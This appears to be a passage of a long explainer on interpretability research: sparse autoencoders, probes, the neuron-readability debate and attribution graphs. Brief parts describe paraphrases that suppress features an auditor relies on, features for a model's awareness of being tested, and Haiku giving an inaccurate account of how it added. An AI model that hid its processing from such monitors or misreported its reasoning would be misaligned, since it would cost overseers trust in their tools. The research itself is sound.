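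To estimate how much of the layer the 4,096 features cover, Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with ones rebuilt from the features and measured the model's loss. The model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP block normally provides, and 94.5% with 131,072 features. The researchers warn against reading 79% as the share of the layer that they understood, because some features have no clear interpretation and each further gain takes many more features.

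### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

A one-layer model is very weak, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model in public use. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model:

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
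|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 33,554,432 |
| Dead features (never active in 10 million tokens) | about 2% | about 35% | about 65% |
| Features still in use | about 1.0 million | about 2.7 million | about 12 million |
| Features around one "San Francisco" feature | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature in the largest autoencoder responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and on photographs, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while Claude answered questions, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

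Other features are more abstract. One is active on mistakes in programs written in three different languages, such as a variable misspelt "rihgt", but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers raised this feature's activation on a correct program, Claude invented an error message. When they set the activation far below zero on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

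These experiments changed the features far more than any ordinary text does. They are good evidence that the directions affect Claude's behaviour in the way the labels suggest, but weaker evidence about what Claude does normally. Another experiment kept the features within their normal range. The researchers gave Claude the unfinished text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much less Claude preferred "sad" to "happy". Of the two features with the largest effect, one responds to people who want to be alone and the other to expressions of sadness. These features help explain how Claude got from the quotation to the emotion, though the experiment covers only one point halfway through the model, not the steps before and after it.

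Templeton and colleagues reported finding features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appears in text. They estimated that an autoencoder needs about a billion features in use to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A combination of other features can still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

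They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of the full set of features, even for the one layer they studied. With the methods of the time, finding all the features in every layer would have taken much more computing than training Claude. They also suspected that Claude spreads some features over several layers, which an autoencoder at one point can't separate. Training minimises error and total strength, but they wanted a correct and readable account of the model, and they had no direct way to measure whether an autoencoder gave them one.

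Anthropic kept some details private, including the model's size, which makes the work harder for outsiders to check. But that cannot explain the missing borough features, because Templeton and colleagues worked for Anthropic and had access to the model.

### Different autoencoders, different features

The last row of the table is an example of feature splitting. When an autoencoder has room for more features, a broad one often divides into several narrower ones. Splitting can reveal distinctions that researchers had not thought to look for. In the one-layer model, the smallest autoencoder has one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and the next larger one has three. The third puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they noticed that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. But splitting also produced over a hundred features for the word "the" in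 different contexts. Nobody knows which level of detail, if any, the model uses.

Absorption is a more serious problem for anyone using a feature as a detector. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which doesn't activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. The penalty encourages this because it is lower when one feature is active than when two are. Someone who looked at the texts that activate the general feature would see only words starting with S and have no reason to suspect that it misses some.

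The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting values often share fewer than half their features, according to Barez and colleagues. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, as the Arabic one did, while rare ones vary a great deal. A rare feature might matter most to someone looking for an unusual and dangerous behaviour, so it would be unwise to rely on one found by a single autoencoder. Mathematical guarantees that such methods will recover the true features generally require the directions to overlap very little, and the features of a language model probably overlap too much.

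Every autoencoder also leaves an error, x − x̂, that none of its features describes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. What an autoencoder leaves out can affect the model's output. In the one-layer model, replacing the real activations with rebuilt ones made predictions worse.

Some readable features may not come from anything the model has learned. Researchers usually grade features with a language model, which reads texts that activate a feature, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. Heap and colleagues found that features from transformers with random parameters got scores similar to those from trained ones, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*.

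Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the parameters of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others. They concluded that the trained model had a richer structure than the shuffled one. The two findings are compatible, because a feature for the word "file" is very easy to describe and predict, so it can score well without showing anything about what training did. A high score is weak evidence on its own, and tests of a feature's effect on the output matter more.

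### Linear probes

A linear probe is a much simpler way to find a direction. Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests. It collects examples, labels each as harmful or harmless, and records the model's activations x on each one. It then fits

p = σ(w · x + b)

where p is the estimated probability that a request is harmful and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The direction w and the constant b are the only things to learn. The probe gives one direction for one concept, and somebody has to choose the concept and label the examples.

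In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, including in kinds of request absent from the training examples. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

One possible reason for this result is that an autoencoder has to describe everything in the activations with a few hundred features, so it may lose information that would help detect harmful requests. A probe uses the full activations and learns only to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But researchers had hoped that the autoencoder's features would be the concepts the model uses, so a detector built from them would work better on unfamiliar requests. The comparison is evidence against this, at least for the autoencoders DeepMind tested.

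Features from a sparse autoencoder can work better than probes when the probes are built from very few examples. Templeton and colleagues made simple probes by taking the activations on an example with the property they wanted and subtracting the activations on an example without it. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to change Claude's behaviour in the expected way, even where a feature from the autoencoder had worked. They added that this does not show that probes are worse in general.

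Autoencoders can also find things that nobody thought to label. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, Claude claimed to have forgotten it, which a transformer cannot do. Templeton and colleagues looked at which features were active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its highest normal value, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget. They would not have known to train a probe for internal conflict. When an investigator has already chosen a concept, though, Barez and colleagues recommend probes and similar methods because they are more direct.

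Even when a probe or feature accurately detects a property, it doesn't show how the model computes that property. A company could have a nearly perfect detector for harmful requests and still be unable to say how its model recognises them.

### Paraphrases that change the active features

An auditor who relies on features needs them to stay much the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this in September 2026 on five small open-weight models, using sparse autoencoders published by other researchers. They used three kinds of paraphrase: minor ones, which replace a single word with a synonym; medium ones, which replace every content word before the word under study; and major ones, in which a language model rewrites the sentence.

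They compared the 20 most active features before and after by dividing the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If the lists share 10 features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Averaged over the layers of each model, the overlaps were:

| Model | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
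| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means about five do. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap after a major paraphrase was 0.05, or about two features.

These are worst cases, not the results of ordinary rewording. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the range of each activation across its paraphrases, then searched within those ranges for the combination that changed the features most. There may be no real sentence that produces that combination. In their main example, the sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online, and the paraphrase changes "someone" to "somebody". A search designed to suppress the four biological features among the top eight removed all four.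 This is a fair test of whether an auditor can trust the features against a determined opponent, but it doesn't mean that the synonym alone would have hidden them.

Some of the instability also comes from the models themselves. Ladner and Althoff found that the model predicted a different next token after 21% of minor paraphrases. If a model processes two sentences differently, an accurate description of the model should show different features for them. The overlap figures therefore combine autoencoder errors with real differences in how the model processes the sentences, and do not show how much is due to each.

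Retraining the autoencoder helped with part of the problem. Ladner and Althoff took an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 and trained it further to stay accurate across the whole range of activations. The largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. However, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive any change within the range. More may survive in practice, but an auditor would have no guarantee. Ladner and Althoff think the model's own fragility is a reasonable explanation for the low number.

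### What researchers use them for in 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, mainly to explore what a model represents. They have published sets of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3.1, so people outside the companies can study features without paying to train their own. To trace circuits, researchers use replacement models that include transcoders, which are related networks that imitate what an MLP block computes.

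Researchers at Anthropic start with conversations in which a model behaved in a worrying way and look for features that were active at the time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) lists examples of such features, including ones that represent distress and the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use a feature as a probe to monitor other conversations, or include it in a larger diagram of how the model produced its answer.

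The work is still slow because an autoencoder gives a separate list of features for every token. Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern grammar or word choice. To shorten the list, a group in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the activations over a whole message and trained an autoencoder on the averages. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the new one had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

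Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the averaged features described a message more completely than the ordinary ones 77% of the time. But the averaged features were less precise. When Claude used them to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary features, which often include specific words from the text.

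## The 2026 claim that neurons were readable all along

Researchers train sparse autoencoders mainly because they believe that a network's neurons are too tangled to study directly. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief is mostly mistaken. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, an AI start-up that does interpretability research, had helped establish the belief. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced the field's standard example of superposition, and later started an OpenAI project that could interpret fewer than 2% of a language model's neurons.

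The essay runs to almost 26,000 words. Landymore reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis.

### Two old examples, read again

Both examples come from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Neuron 55 in its layer 4e responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the field's most famous polysemantic neuron.

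To see what a neuron detects, researchers often have a computer generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so this process tends to add whiskers and fur even if a shape alone would activate the neuron. Cammarata made the process follow the way real photographs activate the neuron and also looked at what lowers its activation. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of his essay on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, reports his new reading that the neuron detects V shapes, such as a fox's face, a jet of flame or the spray from a fireboat, and that round things lower its activation. This is a better description than "cats and cars" because it also covers the fireboat.

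The other example is the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found that InceptionV1 passes the signal from a car detector to a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons, for later neurons to recover from their combined activity. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this. After tracing the connections and cutting some of them, he thinks the "dog" neurons detect anything symmetrical that faces the camera, including a car seen head-on. The signal then continues to separate circuits for cars and dogs. He never saw another circuit like this one, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

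If he is right, the field has lost its original evidence for superposition. Superposition may still exist in language models, and Anthropic's toy networks show that it can occur.

### A retrained network and neurons that grow

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and a design that made it hard for the deeper layers to learn. He retrained the network with later improvements to the design, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the large ones have separate neurons for different kinds of car where the small ones have a single neuron that responds to many.

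In a more severe test, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under superposition, with so much to represent, each of the ten neurons should have represented a mixture of unrelated things. According to 雷峰网, each instead covered a broader category, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

These results show that an image network can work without neurons that mix unrelated concepts. They are weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because the readable network has a different design. Cammarata's argument about the original design relies on what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting related concepts during training, and then concepts related to those. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which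 doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. When he retrained the original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too had come to detect related concepts.

The trouble with this idea is that a determined person can connect almost any two things after the fact. Another of his examples starts with rapeseed flowers and reaches broccoli by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers. Saved checkpoints can show whether the offshoots appeared in the proposed order. It would also help to run a control of the kind that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, by asking people to link concepts picked at random. If those chains are equally convincing, then such chains are not evidence that a neuron is clean.

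### How a program describes a neuron

A large model has far too many neurons for people to examine by hand. The OpenAI project that Cammarata started automated the work for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A language model that sees only this description predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
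3. The program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. The score is their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the description is "mentions of the Titanic" and the passage is "The Titanic left port on Wednesday". The predicted activations are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The real ones are 0, 8, 0, 4, 0 and 0, because the neuron also responds weakly to "port". The correlation is 0.88, and its square, 0.77, is the share of the variation that the description explains. If the researchers ignored activations below 5, the same description would score a perfect 1.

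In 2023 only 5,203 of the descriptions, or 1.7%, explained more than about half the variation. Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model found something similar that year: the median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's main evidence about current language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Models of this kind compute a neuron's activation as a product of two numbers:

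a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the residual stream, g and u are lists of parameters, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is a fixed direction. Since a can be strongly positive or negative, the neuron can add or subtract w, and Cammarata examines these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so even 2% is about 65,000 poles.

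He acknowledges that these figures depend heavily on his choices. If the audit counts weaker activations, a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats. Someone also has to decide whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. The tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. One tool listed apparently unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall score only because early readers wanted a rough number.

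The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 therefore measure different things and don't show a rise in the readable share. The older figure counts descriptions that predict both weak and strong activations well, while the newer one counts poles whose strong activations have a common theme. The figures also come from different models and tools. Nobody has published the 2023 score for Qwen3-32B or the new audit for GPT-2.

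### The companion paper and outside tests

On 10 November, Goodfire published more detailed results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, so the study is not an independent check.

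Tigges and colleagues first tested whether weak activations matter, because the audit mostly ignores them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, an increase of that size would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average.

They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they scored in three ways. Given a description, a model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is easy because even a vague description can rule out most random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Finally, a model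 used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but Tigges and colleagues say that some are genuinely polysemantic. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role related to tornadoes.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. Each model could zero as many neurons as it liked, provided its loss rose by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across Google's Gemma 3 family, but a larger number of them:

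| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched one expert that is active on every token. With that expert counted, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other models with experts, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. Despite its title, the post tests how many neurons a model needs and gives little evidence about whether people can read them.

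In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic. But in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

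This is the best outside support for Cammarata so far, though it uses a different definition of a clean neuron. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

All such results also depend on the texts researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

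### Labelled neurons and unexplained computations

Several prominent researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. He also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

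Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because a person can label a neuron without understanding the computation that joins it to the others. In the network that adds modulo 113, a simple formula at a single frequency fits 433 of the 512 neurons well. An investigator could therefore label 85% of the neurons correctly, with labels such as "rises and falls 14 times between 0 and 112", and still not know that the network adds angles. Nanda and colleagues learned that from how the parameters combine the neurons.

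Labels would still help a great deal. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and reading a label for each, at one per second, would take a little over three days. Reading every multiplication in a model of similar size at that rate would take about a thousand years. But the labels would only list topics, without explaining how those topics produced the next word.

Even perfectly clean neurons would interact in complicated ways. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons that all write to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so their signals interfere and later neurons receive the mixture. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a single neuron is usually not enough to make a model get a fact wrong. The many neurons involved generally represent related concepts, which is encouraging, but researchers still have to work out how they combine. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review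 that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

No company is withholding the answer to either question. Cammarata had access to InceptionV1 in 2019, when he concluded that its car circuit was tangled. With better tools and further experiments, he later reached the opposite conclusion about the same circuit. If he is right about language models, researchers misread networks they could already inspect in full. Hilton's view implies that they need a much better theory of how neurons work together, which no developer has.

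Outsiders could run their tests within seven weeks because Google, Meta, Alibaba and others publish their models' parameters. But, as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs. Open-weight models are enough to test the 90% figure, and inneratom-ai is preparing a labelling study to do so.

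## Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing how features combine to produce a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. For each answer, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one drove the others.

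### Replacing the MLP blocks

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how an MLP block computed them. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a small number of active features. If the predictions are good enough, researchers can replace the MLP blocks with transcoders. This produces a more readable network called a replacement model.

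Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If xₙ is the stream at layer n, the strengths of that layer's features are

aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)

where Eₙ is a matrix of parameters and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer n adds up contributions from the features of all layers so far:

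ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

Each D is another matrix of parameters, and training balances accuracy against sparsity as it does for an autoencoder.

Models often repeat much the same step over several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can combine the repeats. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version used only features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model's mechanism if that model builds up the signal in stages.

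The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The researchers also built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. When they ran that model with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident, which made the test fairly hard. Haiku's transcoder is less accurate, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

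### From one prompt to a graph

A replacement model that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At every layer and token, they add an error term to the transcoder's output, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one.
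3. They fix the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the rescaling factors at the values from the original run.

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on this prompt. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the outputs match because the error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right.

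Once the attention patterns are fixed, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of everything it receives. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 6. If a feature for capital cities contributes 3 and an error term contributes 1, the total is 10, and a tenth of it is unexplained. Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so an investigator can't trace an answer back past one.

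Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which parts matter, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the connections and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, A² gives the influence along routes of two steps, A³ along routes of three, and

A + A² + A³ + …

gives the total influence along all routes. They then discard the nodes and connections with little influence on the answer. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which roughly means that features supplied 87% of the input to the important nodes. With 55 nodes the score was 0.70, and with 27 it was 0.58.

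Researchers then read texts that activate each remaining feature, label the feature, and group features that have the same role on this prompt. The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude because it describes the corrected replacement model. The researchers test it by steering the original model. They change a group of features, often to the negative of their normal value, and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

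The researchers chose the labels and groups before they measured these effects, which makes the tests more convincing. But some of the agreement is automatic, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and features before that layer are bound to change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. The tests are also lenient, since the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. In a more systematic check, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

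### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Two-digit addition is unusually easy to study because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot when each feature is active on all of them. They found that Haiku estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit in parallel:

| Step | Estimating the size | Finding the last digit |
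|---|---|---|
| Read a number | One number is near 57 | One number ends in 9 |
| Combine the two | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path is enough on its own. The graph also has a third path of medium precision, and features for the complete answer hardly appear until the last layers.

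The middle step resembles the addition table that children memorise, for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs from the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature were active for every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers in the same positions, so the feature's totals for these pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for the first two. If both of the first totals pass the threshold, at least one of the others must too, and the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, before it can have one for the sum.

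When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The last-digit path changed while the size estimate stayed mostly intact, which is good evidence that the two are separate. Adding two numbers ending in 9 would give the final 8. However, suppressing the features for 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected from adding two numbers ending in 6, so the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

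One of these features is also active in text where no sum is written. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This strongly supports the label, because they had worked it out from ordinary arithmetic.

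They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, and none of them corresponded to carrying a 1 into a separate sum of the tens. The tens alone come to 80, and the estimate of about 92 already includes the amount that carrying would add. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do addition through a separate process. Its explanation could therefore be wrong without any intent to mislead.

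The features in the graph may not be the simplest way to describe the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues compare their description with one from concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark's description is closer to the Clock, the algorithm that adds numbers as angles. The two descriptions broadly agree, but some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, do not fit a description in terms of angles.

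The researchers made many labelling mistakes even on addition. They first labelled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5, based on the texts that activated it. They could correct this label by checking every possible sum, but they had no such check outside arithmetic. They suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" hide many distinct roles.

### Dallas and a planned rhyme

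Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", which suggests it had not simply memorised a similar sentence. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

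In the rhyming example, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". Steering the same features at other positions had no effect on the last word.

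The researchers then activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. So a word represented in advance can control how a line ends. It is less clear how often Haiku plans on its own, because features for a planned word appeared in only about half the poems they studied. In the others, either Haiku was not planning or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

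### How much the graphs explain

The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. This estimate is a rough impression, and the prompts were not a random sample of how people use Claude, but it is still a better guide to how often the method works than the published examples are.

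The method sometimes fails because error terms take up most of the graph. One prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, asked for malicious software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. For example, Haiku has features that make it decline to answer unless something suppresses them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, an investigator has to know why those features were inactive.

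Feature splitting is another difficulty. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They worked around such problems by grouping features by hand, but this takes time and probably loses information. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Models that reason in writing can produce thousands of words before they answer.

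Secrecy cannot explain these gaps, because the researchers worked for Anthropic, could read and alter every activation in Haiku, and trained its transcoder on a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning text. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the strategies models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Haiku because its parameters are private. They can, however, apply the method to open-weight models such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using software that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 graphics processor would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

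### Explaining attention

The most serious gap comes from fixing the attention patterns. A graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. For example, when "Aunt" recurs in a passage about "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes it with "Sally". The original graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier and omits the essential step, in which the model finds the word that had followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is a step backwards here, because researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller models.

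Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap four months later. A head's attention score comes from multiplying a query at one token by a key at another. If autoencoder features with strengths fᵢ describe the stream at the first token, and features with strengths gⱼ describe it at the second, the score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ Mᵢⱼ + leftover terms

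where Mᵢⱼ depends only on the head's parameters and the two features' directions. The score therefore splits into contributions from pairs of features. With 200 active features at each token there are 40,000 pairs, but a researcher can sort them by size and start with the largest.

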